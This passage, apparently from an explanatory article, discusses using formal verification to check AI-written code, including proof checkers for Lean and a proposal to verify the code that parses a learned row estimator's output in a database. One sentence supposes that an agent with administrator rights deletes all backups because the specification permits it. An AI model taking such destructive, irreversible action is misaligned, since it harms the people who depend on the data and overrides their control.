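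A model that writes proofs need not be trustworthy, because a conventional program checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the checker for Lean, the language used for the Signal proof, is a small program. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The planner has no such check for a row estimator's answers.

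The checker can't determine whether the specification describes what people want. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to define how a program should behave before an AI system can prove that it does, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen in use. If a database's specification allowed any administrator to delete all the backups, a verified server would let an agent with administrator rights delete them.

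In a database with learned components, the code that reads a model's replies is a good place to start. It may be only a few hundred lines long, and most of its specification fits in one sentence. For any input bytes, the code must return either an error or a row count between zero and the largest possible result, within a fixed time and without writing outside its own buffer.
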